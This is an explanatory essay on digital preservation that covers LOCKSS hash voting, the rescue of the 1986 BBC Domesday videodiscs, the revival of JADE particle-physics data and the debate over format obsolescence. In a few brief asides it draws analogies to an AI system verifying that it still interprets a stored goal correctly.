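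Even a perfect vote may not mean the copies are identical. Web pages contain advertisements, download counts and greetings to the reader, so two libraries that fetch the same article often receive different bytes. If the boxes hashed those pages unfiltered, healthy copies would lose votes. The programmers therefore write filters that remove the changeable parts before hashing, as the LOCKSS Program's *Hash Filter* describes. Somebody has to decide, for each publisher's site, which parts of a page belong to the article. If a filter removes part of the article, damage to that part will never affect a vote. Rosenthal says keeping the filters accurate was a continual task.

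The 12 boxes can also hold matching copies of a file that nobody can open, since hashing a file doesn't require understanding its format. CLOCKSS accepts files in any format, including proprietary ones, and said in documents from about 2014 that fully validating them is not always practical. For material collected from websites, it made the publisher responsible for ensuring that readers can understand it. A count of file types at the time found 6,850 files in a format for crystal structures and 5,260 in a format for chemical drawings. CLOCKSS regarded changes in such formats as a problem for chemists.

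Rosenthal thinks this is a sensible risk. The web's main formats change very slowly because many different programs share them, and he would rather spend money on collecting pages that might otherwise disappear. His team demonstrated a way to convert old formats on request but never expected to need it. But his argument is about which danger is greater for web pages, and it doesn't change what a hash can detect. An AI system that kept 12 copies of its goal and compared them in the same way could repair a flipped bit, but the vote wouldn't show whether the system still interpreted the goal the same way.

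When a contested poll splits 6 to 6, the hashes show that the copies differ but not which version is right. A librarian might see that one copy breaks off halfway through a sentence, or that somebody has changed a number in a table, but only if they can open the files.

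## The BBC Domesday discs: durable media, vanishing machines

In 1986 the BBC published a survey of life in Britain on a pair of videodiscs. Good copies of the discs survived, but reading them took a special player and a computer equipped to work with it, and few of those were left by 2002. Several groups have since rescued the material, using different methods partly because they disagreed about what to save.

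### What the discs held and how the system worked

William the Conqueror commissioned the original Domesday Book, a survey of England, in 1086. For its 900th anniversary, the BBC producer Peter Armstrong planned a modern equivalent, with schools doing much of the surveying. More than a million people took part. Andy Finney, who produced much of the video, tells the project's history in *The BBC Domesday Project* on his website, ATSF.

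The Community Disc divided the country into more than 24,000 blocks, each four kilometres by three. The BBC asked schools for three photographs and up to 20 screens of text about a block, and let them choose the subjects. For the block containing York Minster, one of Britain's finest cathedrals, the pictures show a woman ironing, a row of terraced houses and a street. The National Disc held statistics, photographs, newspaper articles, news film and "surrogate walks", which let the user explore a place such as a farm by clicking on the screen.

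The BBC wanted tens of thousands of still pictures. The JPEG format did not exist yet, so a digital picture of television quality would have taken up about 300 kilobytes, and a CD-ROM could have held only about 2,200 of them. One side of an analogue videodisc held 54,000. Still pictures need no sound, so Philips replaced the sound on its LaserVision discs with digital data, at six kilobytes per picture, or 324 megabytes a side. It called the new format LV-ROM.

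| Part | What it did |
|---|---|
| LV-ROM disc | Held analogue pictures and digital data |
| Philips VP415 player | Read both, and mixed the computer's text and graphics with the picture |
| SCSI card | Carried data and commands between the player and the computer |
| Videodisc Filing System chip | Let the computer treat the data on the disc as files on a very large read-only disk |
| BBC Master computer with a second processor | Ran the search and display program, which was itself on the disc |

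Programmers at the software company Logica wrote that program in BCPL, an ancestor of the language C. They compiled it into instructions for an imaginary computer, and a small program called a virtual machine carried out those instructions on the real computer. The same compiled program could then also run on school computers made by Research Machines.

Some of the pictures users saw were not stored anywhere and existed only while the whole system was running. To show unemployment across a region, for example, the computer drew coloured squares from the digital data while the player displayed an analogue map. The player mixed the two so that the map showed through the squares.

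Few people ever saw it. The package cost about £5,000 according to Finney's website, or £4,000 according to an article he wrote with two of the later rescuers. Either price was more than twice what the team had expected, and many schools couldn't afford it.

### The "unreadable" discs of 2002

At the launch of the Digital Preservation Coalition on 27 February 2002, the broadcaster Loyd Grossman cited the discs as an example of records in danger. The following Sunday, McKie and Thorpe wrote in the Observer article *Digital Domesday Book lasts 15 years, not 1,000* that the project was "now unreadable", while the book of 1086 was in fine condition. The discs became the standard example of digital loss.

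The discs were in fact readable. McKie and Thorpe themselves wrote that a handful of the computers still existed. After the launch, Jeffrey Darlington of the National Archives found that the system its Keeper had received in 1986 still worked. He, Finney and the programmer Adrian Pearce describe this in *Domesday Redux*, published in Ariadne. Objections to the story appeared within days. Prelinger (2002), in *Digital Domesday Book lasts 15 years not 1000*, passed on a message from Leo Enticknap, who called the story "full of errors, inaccuracies and exaggerations" and remembered using the discs at school with a different computer. O'Donnell (2004), in *The Doomsday Machine*, concluded that the project had only ever been difficult to access.

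The comparison with parchment was also a little unfair. Finney wonders how many of the journalists had tried to read the original book, which is in handwritten Latin. Reading it takes specialist knowledge, but universities still teach Latin, while nobody was making the VP415 players needed to read the discs.

The main danger was that the last machines would fail. By 2003, wear between the disc and the player's spindle meant that loading a disc required care on most systems. The computer tapes from which Philips had taken the digital data were almost certainly lost. Every disc carried a full copy of that data for its side, so one good disc was enough to recover it, but only with a working player.

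Finney thinks the BBC lost track of the project because nobody felt responsible for it. The corporation made its interactive production team redundant in 1990, and Domesday was neither a television nor a radio programme, so no other department took it on.

### CAMiLEON: imitating the old machines

CAMiLEON, a research project at the universities of Leeds and Michigan, set out to show that emulation could work for preservation. Its team copied the data from the discs using a surviving player and digitised the pictures. They then adapted an existing emulator of the BBC Micro, the computer family that included the Master, and added imitations of the second processor and the videodisc player. They demonstrated the result in Leeds on 2 December 2002. It ran much of the three interactive disc sides, including the transparent overlays, on an ordinary PC.

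The team needed to know how the hardware behaved, down to the commands passed between computer and player. Much of that knowledge survived because the BBC Micro had been popular and hobbyists had kept its software running. The team didn't have to work out how the data files were organised, because the original program could still read them.

Innovations Report's *CAMiLEON*, an announcement of the demonstration, declared the project rescued. Paul Wheatley, who managed CAMiLEON, was more modest in a 2011 blog post, Open Planets Foundation's *BBC Domesday Reloaded needs emulation to finish the job*. He called the emulator "a slightly clunky prototype" and said money to turn it into something the public could use had been hard to find. He also admitted that software built specially for Domesday did little to support the team's argument that emulation would suit many kinds of material. The programme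 for Computer Conservation Society's *The BBC Domesday Book Project and its Legacy* (2009) lists a talk about the discs by David Holdsworth, who worked on them at Leeds, with "aggressive rescue" in its title.

### Adrian Pearce: sixteen months without a manual

Pearce's wife, Sally, had led a group of trainee teachers who collected data for the 1986 project. In December 2001 she suggested putting the Community Disc on Windows PCs for her current students. The University of Brighton had a complete system in storage, and it still worked, but Pearce had no technical documentation for it.

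Pearce connected the BBC computer to a PC by a serial cable and began copying files. A whole side plays in 36 minutes at normal speed, but some single files took more than 50 hours to copy. The strain soon destroyed the computer's main circuit board. Pearce found a replacement and eventually copied over 300 megabytes of text, unexplained bytes and compiled programs.

He then had to work out what the bytes meant, the same problem as with 41 42 43 44 but with far more data. He studied the files in hexadecimal, looking for patterns, and learned from 1980s programming books how programmers of the time arranged an index. He knew from using the system what the data had to produce, and he asked himself how he would have programmed that in 1986.

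The maps use British, Irish and French grids, and some references look the same in the British and Irish grids but refer to different places, so somebody could decode a reference correctly and still attach a photograph to the wrong country. The search index was also a puzzle because it held stems instead of whole words, so "farms" and "farming" would both appear under "farm". Martin Porter, who had designed the search system, had recently published his stemming rules as a C program, and Pearce built his own search on that program.

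The work took sixteen months. Pearce's version showed the map, text and photographs side by side, which the original could not do. It covered only the Community Disc, and Pearce did not try to reproduce the look of the 1986 system. The National Archives installed it in its library at Kew in 2003, and a public website followed in 2004. Pearce died in January 2008, and the site went offline soon afterwards. Wheatley also blames "some poor technology choices" for its short life.

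### The master tapes

Pearce started by capturing pictures from the discs, but Finney was looking for a better source, the analogue videotapes from which Philips had made them. Armstrong had kept the tapes for three of the four disc sides at home, in his loft according to the Ariadne article and in his office according to ATSF. A spare copy of the fourth turned up in a BBC vault.

In January 2003, a BBC engineer played the tapes for the first time in almost 17 years. Three were perfect. The fourth showed slight damage, like fine scratching, but seemed to improve each time he played it.

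The tapes used PAL, Britain's analogue television system, which combines colour and brightness in a single signal. Separating them cleanly is difficult, and it was harder than usual here because PAL's colour signal repeats every eight fields (a field is half a frame), but each Domesday picture has only two. BBC engineers reprogrammed a decoder of their own design to handle single frames.

The new digital pictures had none of the patterning and speckling visible on the discs. But they contained no text, statistics or software, so they were useful only alongside data from a disc. The transfer relied on machines that could still play the tapes and on engineers' knowledge of PAL, both of which Finney thought had barely survived.

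The BBC and the National Archives each received a set on Digital Betacam, a broadcast videotape format. Finney never expected it to last forever, but he was confident that somebody would still have a machine to play it in 2020. A man whose company had digitised about 16,000 videotapes called the format a poor choice in the comments on *Digitizing Domesday Disks*, an article on the electronics hobbyist website Hackaday. He had found digital videotape much less reliable than computer tape, and would have stored the pictures as ordinary files. According to Finney, all the still pictures now take up about 200 gigabytes without any loss of quality, which fits on a cheap drive.

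### Which pictures are the record?

The CAMiLEON team objected to Finney's plan to use the tapes. They wanted to reproduce the experience of using the system in 1986, and argued that the slight speckling pupils saw in the pictures was part of it. Darlington and his colleagues wanted the best pictures available, in a form that would last. They compared the disagreement to the one over playing Bach on a piano, which purists reject because he wrote the music before pianos existed.

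Both sides had good arguments. Finney accepts that flaws are a valid part of a historical object but says this is no reason to lose a better source. It would be hard to justify throwing away a sharper map because a worn or imperfect disc once blurred it. But much of the National Disc makes little sense as separate files. O'Donnell points out that its text, maps, video and statistics often gained meaning from how the system combined them. Wheatley considered the interface the greatest potential loss because it had offered zooming maps, a sophisticated search and virtual walks years before these were common.

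Checksums can help verify a reading of the discs' digital data, because two clean readings of the same side should match exactly. The pictures are analogue, so they have no original sequence of bits to match. If somebody digitises the same frame twice from the same disc, tiny variations in the signal will almost certainly produce different checksums, even if the results look identical.

An archive that has digitised one picture from the disc and another from the tape can use checksums to keep both unchanged, but not to decide which is the record. The first is a copy of what viewers saw, and the second is a copy of what the BBC recorded before Philips pressed the discs. Making the "best" version also involved choices. Finney's pictures were 702 points wide and 576 high, but television points are not square and those on a computer screen are. To correct the shapes, he had to stretch each picture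 sideways or shrink it vertically. He shrank them because BBC engineers advised him that people notice horizontal sharpness more. Stretching them would also have been correct, but every checksum would have been different.

In the OAIS standard's terms, the two groups were serving different designated communities. Someone studying Britain in the 1980s is probably better off with the National Archives' version, while someone studying early multimedia needs the emulator. Wheatley similarly wrote in 2011 that different approaches can meet different needs.

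### Testing a copy against a working original

Both groups benefited from having the original machines to compare with their copies. Darlington, Finney and Pearce called a working original "invaluable" for validation, particularly where the look of the screen and the user's interaction with it matter. They thought the rescue had come just in time.

*BBC Domesday Preservation Project*, a diary kept by volunteers at the Centre for Computing History, a museum in Cambridge, describes how they used the same method in 2010. They got one system working by swapping parts between two broken ones. One volunteer, Alasdair, then sat beside it with the raw data on his laptop and tried to work out how the National Disc stored its graphs. If he suspected that a certain byte set the height of a bar, he could call up the graph and check. He decoded a good deal this way, but there was much he couldn't explain.

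Like the preservation objectives in OAIS, this kind of comparison tests whether people have interpreted the data correctly, but only in the cases they think to check. It also has to happen while the original still runs. After that, an emulator can serve as the reference only if somebody has already checked it against a real machine. An AI system that replaced the software interpreting its goal would have a similar problem. To find out whether the goal still meant the same thing, it would need a working copy of the old software and well-chosen cases for comparing it with the new software.

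The Cambridge volunteers found the old equipment more durable than its reputation suggested. It kept working through copying runs of 14 hours or more, including one that took most of a day and night for a single side of a disc.

### The 2011 website and the volunteers

In May 2011, for the project's 25th anniversary, the BBC put the Community Disc's photographs, text and maps on a website called Domesday Reloaded and invited people to add new pictures and information until the end of October. Wheatley was glad to see it but found it awkward to use, less inventive than the original and with a poorer layout than Pearce's. The BBC left out the National Disc, whose copyright problems were still unresolved.

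Domesday Reloaded closed in June 2018 after seven years. Pearce's website had lasted less than four years, while some of the 1986 machines are still running. The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Data from BBC Domesday Project*, now directs readers to the UK Government Web Archive.

Since then, volunteers have gone back to the discs themselves. The Domesday86 project aims to recreate the original experience with modern hardware and software. Its Domesday Duplicator records the raw signal from a videodisc player 40 million times a second, or about 86 billion times for a full side. Software then extracts the pictures, sound and data. The device works with most LaserDisc players, so it doesn't depend on the rare VP415, and anyone who writes better decoding software can run it on existing recordings. Finney had imagined a similar scanner for videotape that would capture the magnetism and leave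 the decoding to software.

The volunteers have put recordings of several sets of discs online. Domesday86's *Domesday LaserDisc images preserved on the Internet Archive* explains that where they have more than one copy of a disc, they can combine the recordings by taking the middle value at each point. This removes a scratch found on only one disc, but not a flaw found in every pressing. LOCKSS similarly uses votes among copies to identify a damaged file. The combined picture can be cleaner than what viewers saw in 1986, so even people who want to preserve the discs as they were have to decide which faults to keep.

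When Hackaday covered the Duplicator in 2018, the old disagreement resumed in the comments. An engineer who had worked on the tape transfer objected to any suggestion that the material still needed saving, since archives already had the pictures, text and index data. The Duplicator's developer replied that nobody could start up a Domesday system from a videotape, that the public couldn't get at the archived copies, and that the tapes didn't include later discs for the same system, on subjects such as volcanoes and the countryside. The engineer thought CAMiLEON had shown that exact reproduction was not particularly worthwhile. The developer strongly disagreed, because he took preservation to mean keeping a thing the same.

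Anyone can now try the original interface in a web browser. *The BBC Domesday System*, from the Centre for Computing History, offers an emulator that runs both sides of the Community Disc and the interactive side of the National Disc. The museum built it with help from Domesday86, starting from the same BBC Micro emulator that CAMiLEON had adapted, and also keeps several real systems for visitors. The Computer Conservation Society's *BBC Micro* describes another emulator, which reads the disc images from a web server, as "only intermittently operational".

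## The JADE experiment: particle data that needed its software and its physicists

Some of the people who rescued the Domesday discs could check their work against a machine from 1986. The physicists who revived the data from JADE, a particle detector in Hamburg, had no working original because their laboratory had closed the experiment and reused the accelerator. They had tapes, old code and a few colleagues who remembered how it all worked. They could also compare their results with other experiments' measurements of the same force of nature, a test nobody had for Domesday.

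### From wire signals to particles

JADE recorded collisions from 1979 to 1986 at PETRA, a ring 2.3 kilometres around at the DESY laboratory. Bethke and Wagner (2022) tell its history in *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e− collider*. PETRA collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, at energies of 12 to 46.7 GeV. (One GeV is the energy an electron gains from a billion volts.) When an electron and a positron meet, they can annihilate and produce a quark and an antiquark, which show up as two narrow sprays of particles called jets. Sometimes a quark also gives off a gluon, the particle that carries the strong force between quarks, and a third jet appears. JADE and its rivals at PETRA discovered the gluon this way in 1979.

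A drum of gas containing 1,536 sensing wires sat at the center of the detector. A charged particle crossing the drum knocked electrons off the gas atoms, and the electrons drifted to nearby wires. According to Movilla Fernández (2003), in *A Guide to the Resurrected JADE Data and Software*, the computers stored four 16-bit whole numbers for each hit: one identifying the wire and the hit, two giving the pulse heights at the two ends of the wire, and one giving the drift time.

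Suppose the drift time is 400 nanoseconds. Electrons drift through this gas at about 5 centimetres per microsecond, so the particle passed about 2 centimetres from the wire. To calculate this distance, a reader has to know the unit of time, the drift speed and how the magnetic field bends the electrons' path. The drift time doesn't show which side of the wire the particle passed, so the builders shifted the wires alternately 0.15 millimetres to either side, and only the right choice of side gives a smooth track. The ratio of the two pulse heights gives the position along the wire. A program then fits a curve through up to 48 such points, and the curvature gives the particle's momentum.

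More than 2,500 blocks of lead glass surrounded the drum and measured the energy of particles such as photons. Each block needed its own conversion factor. Some blocks produced constant electronic noise, and the list of noisy blocks changed from run to run. Movilla Fernández counts about 17 groups of calibration constants, each valid from a particular date.

Even a well-reconstructed collision needs correcting before it can be used as a measurement, because the detector missed some particles and measured others imprecisely. In 1980, nine of the drum's 96 cells stopped working. Physicists correct for such faults with a simulation. They generate imaginary collisions from a theory, track each particle through a model of the detector, and produce artificial hits in the same format as the real ones. Then they run the usual reconstruction and compare the results with the simulated collisions. In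 an invented example, if the programs recognised 800 of 1,000 simulated three-jet collisions, a physicist who found 80 real ones would estimate that 100 had occurred. A real correction also has to allow for two-jet collisions that look like three-jet ones. Testing a new theory usually means simulating new collisions, so the old correction factors alone would have been of limited use to later physicists.

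In OAIS terms, the constants, reconstruction programs and simulation are representation information. Much of it was at greater risk than the data.

### Boxes, cartridges and a green printout

The JADE collaboration finished its original analyses in about 1991 and had no plan for the data after that. DESY's computer centre was short of space and deleted archive tapes that nobody had used for a while, unless the responsible physicist answered its warnings. Physicists could protect software by declaring it "holy". In the winter of 1991/92, DESY moved JADE's terabyte of data out of the centre in 23 aluminium boxes, each so heavy that it took a fork-lift to move. By 1995 DESY needed the space where the boxes were stored, and in 1996 it decided to retire the IBM mainframe that the tapes were made for. The minutes of a later reunion, JADE (2009), include a speech by Rolf Felst, who had led the collaboration.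 He recalled being asked whether the tapes could be thrown away, since nobody was interested in them any more.

Starting in 1995, Jan Olsson, a JADE software expert still at DESY, organised the copying privately. By summer 1997 the data were on 600 newer cartridges, with a second set on 200 smaller tapes in a colleague's office. The copies left out about 600 gigabytes of the rawest readings and kept the collisions that JADE's filters had selected.

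To convert the records, Olsson needed the source code of BOS, a 1979 program library. DESY no longer had it, although somebody had declared it untouchable. *Experience from re-analysis of PETRA (and LEP) data* (Bethke, Biebel and colleagues, 2009) reports that the computer centre in Tokyo still had an old version. JADE's Tokyo group had run a copy of DESY's software on its own mainframe in the 1980s because it couldn't afford to keep its students in Hamburg.

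The copying program preserved the bits, but for years nobody could use the copied records. The program treated every record as a row of 32-bit units, although JADE had saved memory by mixing 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. When a program reverses the bytes in each 32-bit unit to suit a machine with the opposite byte order, it also swaps neighbouring 16-bit numbers, such as a wire number and a pulse height. In 2003 Movilla Fernández described the copied records as "not readable as yet", because nobody had translated them back and the revived software couldn't handle the new format. Olsson completed the translation in two stages, in 2005 and 2008.

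In the meantime, physicists worked from a simpler set of files that listed the momentum and energy of each reconstructed particle. The rescuers had converted these files to plain text in 1996 so that any later computer could read them, even though this made them larger. The new physics results came mainly from these files.

A small file that recorded the luminosity of each run had disappeared. Luminosity measures how many chances to collide the beams provided, and without it nobody can turn a count of collisions into a rate. The file had been on a private account, and DESY had cleared it out along with the old tapes. A search among JADE members around the world found no copy. Then, in about 1997, Olsson was tidying his office and found a printout on green recycled paper, too faint for a scanner to read. A secretary at Aachen spent four weeks retyping it. A checksum routine in the revived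 software then caught her typing errors. Bethke and colleagues report four errors, while Bethke and Wagner report five.

### Old code and the people who knew it

Siegfried Bethke, then a professor at Aachen, wanted to analyse the data with theories that hadn't existed in the 1980s. From 1996 his student Pedro Movilla Fernández worked with Olsson to get the programs running on newer computers. Kluth (2014), in *JADE resurrection*, lists the obstacles: several obsolete dialects of Fortran, six-character variable names, code that served as its own documentation ("the code is the comment"), no record of versions and a missing library of DESY routines.

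They finished in 1999, on IBM workstations that used the same byte order as the old mainframe. Kluth calls it "pure luck" that DESY had bought IBM machines. The programs stayed tied to that byte order until after 2015, when Andrii Verbytskyi in Munich moved them to Linux using compilers that can handle both byte orders.

Movilla Fernández found the documentation scattered across old notes and doctoral theses, and partly ambiguous. Kluth credits Olsson's advice with helping the team work through it. Eleven years after the programs first ran again, Bethke (2010) wrote in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* that analysing the data still took experts, who worked in Munich and at DESY. So some of the knowledge needed to use the data was still in a few people's heads. At the 2009 reunion, Felst named ten colleagues who had died, among them the man in charge of collecting the data and an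 important contributor to the software.

By then, no one could answer some questions about the data. The team had two versions of the particle files, one rescued from DESY's mainframe and the other from tapes found in Heidelberg. For the same runs at about 44 GeV, one yielded 3,940 usable collisions and the other 4,397. Movilla Fernández could find no document explaining how the two versions differed. The rescue had also introduced formatting errors into the calibration files, and he repaired by hand the ones he could see.

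The team never found the program that simulated JADE's detector for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. It is described as "eternally lost" in the minutes from 2009, and Bethke and Wagner had given up on it by 2022. The real muon signals are still in the data, but physicists can't use the revived simulation to determine how often the detector would have missed or misidentified a muon.

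Kluth put the cost of the whole revival up to 2014 at less than €1 million. Salaries and travel cost about €850,000 and hardware less than €100,000, so roughly 90% of the money went on people. The work took about 12 person-years, including the physics analysis as well as the rescue.

### How the strong force weakens with energy

The strong force gets weaker as the energy of a collision rises, so that quarks very close together behave almost as if they were free. Physicists call this asymptotic freedom, and David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer won the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering it in the theory. The strength of the force is a number called the strong coupling, α. To a first approximation, at energies like JADE's,

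α(Q) = α(M) / [1 + 0.61 × α(M) × ln(Q²/M²)]

where Q is the energy of the collision and M is a reference energy of 91.2 GeV, the mass of a particle called the Z. If α is 0.117 at the reference energy, the formula gives about 0.13 at 44 GeV and 0.16 at 14 GeV. The change is larger at low energies, where JADE's data are unique.

JADE had published early evidence of this weakening in 1988, but the measurements were rough. Bethke summarizes the results from PETRA's time as a coupling of 0.14 ± 0.02 at 35 GeV. That range, 0.12 to 0.16, is wider than the change the formula predicts between 14 and 44 GeV.

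The new analysis used six measures of the shape of a collision, at six energies, along with much more precise theoretical calculations. It gave a coupling of 0.1172 ± 0.0051 at the reference energy. JADE's data alone ruled out a constant coupling at the 99% confidence level. By 2013 the revived data had led to ten journal papers and three doctoral theses.

The team also made good use of collisions that the original experiment had largely ignored. In the 1980s, simulations had described the data at 14 and 22 GeV poorly, even when physicists readjusted them for each energy. Physicists at LEP, a larger collider at CERN, later developed better models and tuned them to collisions at about 91 GeV. Bethke's group ran these models at JADE's energies without changing the settings and found that they matched the old data down to 14 GeV. Bethke called this one of the first surprises of the project.

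### Agreement as a test of meaning

The team first tested whether the revived programs behaved like the originals. A physicist clearing out a laboratory in Heidelberg had found a few tapes of collisions that JADE had simulated in the 1980s, and the team compared these with newly simulated ones. The Domesday volunteers used their working machine for the same kind of test.

Comparing the results with other experiments also tested whether the numbers still described real collisions. The same analysis, run separately on data from OPAL, a LEP detector with different hardware, gave couplings at higher energies that lie on the same predicted curve as JADE's. The JADE result also agrees with the world average and with JADE's own earlier papers. A badly misread file might produce one plausible value by accident, but it would be very unlikely to produce a series of values that fall with energy at the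 right rate and fit the same curve as another experiment's.

This is strong evidence that the team read the data correctly, though the two measurements were less independent than they look. Bethke's group converted JADE's data to OPAL's format and ran the same analysis software on both, so a mistake in that software could have affected both results in the same way. Small errors could also go unnoticed within the uncertainty of about 4%, and physicists who expect a certain answer may stop looking for mistakes once they get it.

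Agreement also tests only the parts of the data that a measurement uses. Thrust, for example, is a common measure of a collision's shape. A program calculates it by finding the direction along which the particles' momenta add up to the most, then dividing that sum by the total magnitude of the momenta. Two perfectly narrow, opposite jets give 1, and an evenly spread burst gives 0.5. If a calibration error made every momentum 5% too large, the thrust would not change. The analysis also compares proportions of collisions, so it doesn't need the luminosities. A correct value for the strong coupling is therefore no reason to trust the retyped printout, and physicists have to rely on its checksum instead.

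A test like this needs something outside the archive that other people can measure, such as the strong force, which is the same in every laboratory. An AI system checking whether it still understood an old goal correctly would have no independent measurement of what the goal's author had meant.

### DPHEP's four levels

The JADE revival became the standard argument for planning ahead. In 2009 physicists set up a study group on Data Preservation in High Energy Physics (DPHEP), which later became an international collaboration. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) reports on its work and defines an experiment's data as everything people created in planning, running and using the experiment. That includes software, manuals and "diffuse knowledge", which is found in such places as minutes, slides, logbooks and address books.

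DPHEP distinguishes four levels of preservation, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the experiment keeps | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra information behind its publications, such as the exact numbers in a plot | Understand and reuse published results |
| 2 | Data in a simplified form | Teach, and carry out simple exercises |
| 3 | The data format and software that physicists used for analysis | Carry out a full analysis that relies on the existing reconstruction |
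| 4 | Raw data, with the reconstruction and simulation software | Reconstruct and simulate collisions afresh, with better methods |

JADE doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its plain-text particle files seem to belong to level 2, which Basaglia and colleagues consider typically too little for a new analysis. The files were enough for ten papers because the team could also run the simulation, which belongs to level 4.

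An experiment that aims for the higher levels can freeze its software in its original environment or keep adapting it to new systems. Freezing takes less work at first, but the systems around the software still change. Basaglia and colleagues mention that analyses of public data from CMS, an experiment at CERN, ran in a frozen system until the data servers raised their security requirements beyond what it could meet. Adapting the software avoids this, but somebody has to check each new version, and the physicists who would notice a wrong result gradually leave once an experiment ends. Diaconu and Schwickerath (2025), in *Hidden treasures*, think that merely storing the data and freezing the software is bound to fail.

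Basaglia and colleagues estimate that spending less than 1% of a facility's construction cost on preservation raises its scientific output by 10% or more, yet they report that most of the long-term work still depends on volunteers. BaBar, an experiment in California, was still publishing when it lost its host laboratory's support in 2021 and had to move its data and analysis elsewhere.

### Writing down what people know

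In September 2025 a panel of the International Committee for Future Accelerators, which oversees DPHEP, issued detailed advice based partly on the four levels. In *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP*, Campana, Chakaberia and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments can collect the necessary knowledge effectively only while people are still using the data. They want all code to come with enough documentation for other researchers to run it, and a separate explanation of its design for those who will maintain it. Because researchers tend to see documentation as a chore outside their real work, the panel wants employers to count it in performance reviews.

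Several of the recommendations would have helped JADE. Campana and colleagues advise experiments to preserve luminosities, calibrations and file catalogues, and to use a central store to record every version of the corrections that physicists apply to the data. They suggest publishing the useful parts of internal notes and avoiding proprietary formats that may be unreadable in 30 years. They also want laboratories to employ permanent staff who understand the old systems.

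Documentation can look complete to the people who wrote it because they fill the gaps from memory. The panel therefore recommends regular campaigns in which scientists from outside an experiment try to reproduce selected results from its public data. This tests whether the documentation is enough for someone who can't ask a colleague. It also extends the designated community beyond the experiment's own members.

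JADE's members were reluctant to open their data in 2009, partly because of the work involved, but they agreed unanimously to do so in 2022. Anyone can now download the data, a worked example, and a virtual machine that runs the software. CERN Open Data's *About JADE* warns that using the data still takes some understanding of particle physics and of how the detector worked.

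## Office files, web pages and online artworks: how often formats become unreadable

Physicists now advise experiments to avoid formats that may be unreadable in 30 years, but archivists have never agreed on how likely formats are to become unreadable. In 1995 Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, predicted that most formats would not stay readable for long. David Rosenthal, whose LOCKSS boxes store files in any format, replied that widely used formats hardly ever become unreadable. So far, most old files in popular formats still open, but they don't always show what they used to.

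### Rothenberg's case for keeping the original software

Rothenberg's *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999) expands his January 1995 *Scientific American* article. He imagines his grandchildren exploring an attic in 2045 and finding a CD-ROM and a letter. According to the letter, the disc holds the key to his fortune. They can read the letter unaided, but to read the disc they need a drive, software to control it, and a program that can interpret the file.

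He expected all of these to disappear quickly. Whatever their physical lifetime, he estimated, CDs, tapes and magnetic disks would each be obsolete after about five years on average. (CD drives were still on sale decades later.)

He also showed why a file can't contain everything needed to read it. Suppose the first four bits of a file give the number of bits in each character that follows, and those four bits are 0111, or 7. A reader who doesn't know that this label is four bits long might read the first five bits, 01111, as 15, then divide the rest of the file in the wrong places. Adding a label that gives the length of the first label would create the same problem. Some explanation has to be readable without a computer, like the letter in the attic.

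Most of Rothenberg's argument concerns files more complicated than plain text. A word-processor file contains layout commands and a spreadsheet contains formulas, both written for a particular program to carry out. Rothenberg concluded that such a file is itself a program, and that the document exists only when the right software runs it. He asked whether someone who saves a spreadsheet as a plain table, without the formulas, has kept its content.

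This made him distrust migration. Organisations convert the files they are using and can seldom justify paying to convert the rest. Like Smith, he compared conversion to translation. If people had translated Homer and thrown away the early versions, no scholar could have recovered them by translating backwards, or even worked out what was missing. New software might also be unable to do what the old software did.

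Rothenberg also didn't think agreed standards would help for long. The best candidate was the relational database, which stores data in linked tables and has an exact mathematical definition. But vendors had added their own features, and he expected a newer design, the object-oriented database, to replace it. That hasn't happened, and relational databases are still in everyday use.

In 1999, Jeff Rothenberg proposed leaving the file unchanged and keeping everything needed to run it: the program that created it, the operating system, and a description of the hardware detailed enough to write an emulator from. This was mostly theory at the time, although hobbyists were already emulating old games machines. CAMiLEON produced its Domesday emulator in 2002.

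Rothenberg admitted that he had few documented cases of data lost for good. The best known was the 1960 US census, whose tapes became obsolete faster than expected. Staff copied most of the data in time, and the original returns survived on microfilm. He suggested that the real losses may be among records that nobody has thought to look for, since people rescue the ones they already value. He may have been right, but his prediction is hard to test because nobody can count losses that have gone unnoticed.

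### Rosenthal: rare formats die, popular ones don't

In the lecture slides *How are we “Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents”?*, Rosenthal (2009) thought Rothenberg had described the early 1990s accurately but wrongly expected the future to be like them. Rosenthal recalled a market with many kinds of processor, several operating systems, and rival word processors that each had their own format. Microsoft profited when a new version of Word wrote files that older versions couldn't open, because people had to upgrade. On the web, publishers want as many readers as possible, and the maker of a free browser gains nothing by breaking old pages.

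Office workers were annoyed that their old software couldn't read new files, whereas archives need new software that can read old files. Software companies find it hard to drop support for old files. On his blog in 2014, Rosenthal recalled that Microsoft had tried six years earlier to remove support for some very old formats, and had badly overestimated how much of the burden its customers would accept. His slides give the older example of Kirk McKusick's Unix file system, which after 30 years could still read every disk it had ever written, although disks had become a million times bigger.

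Rosenthal's argument relied most on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and rebuild. If a program that reads a format is open source, programmers can adapt it to new machines, and its code also documents the format. Programmers already keep every version for their own purposes. Rosenthal therefore considered any format with an open-source reader safe. The OAIS standard, however, warns against relying on working programs.

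In *Format obsolescence*, Rosenthal (2010) concluded that obsolescence is rare, "happening infrequently to rare formats". He asked why 15 years of preparing for migration had not rescued any significant content, and argued that open source and emulation would be cheaper and more effective.

He also had an economic argument for waiting. Suppose converting a collection would cost £100,000 in 30 years' time. If money grows at 3% a year above inflation, an archive would need to set aside about £41,000 today. If the chance that anyone will need the conversion is one in ten, the expected cost falls to about £4,100. The tools will probably be better by then too.

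Waiting works well for a format like PDF, because public code contains most of what a later programmer would need. It would have been a bad choice for JADE, because much of the knowledge about its files was in the heads of a few physicists, and each year of delay made the rescue harder.

The two men disagreed less about emulation than their tone suggests. According to the Library of Congress (2009), Rosenthal told an audience there that "Jeff was right about emulation, but wrong about why you would do emulation". Companies had developed emulation because it made software safer and easier to test, so archivists could use tools that others were already paying for.

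### The search for a dead format

Rosenthal (2010) claimed that nobody had ever shown him a convincing example of a format in wide use since 1995 whose content was no longer practically accessible. That year at iPRES, the main conference on digital preservation, he asked whether anyone present had ever had to convert files in a popular format to keep them readable, and nobody had. He excluded many formats from before 1995, which he accepted might need "software archeology", and games and other copy-protected material, where he thought the obstacles were mostly legal.

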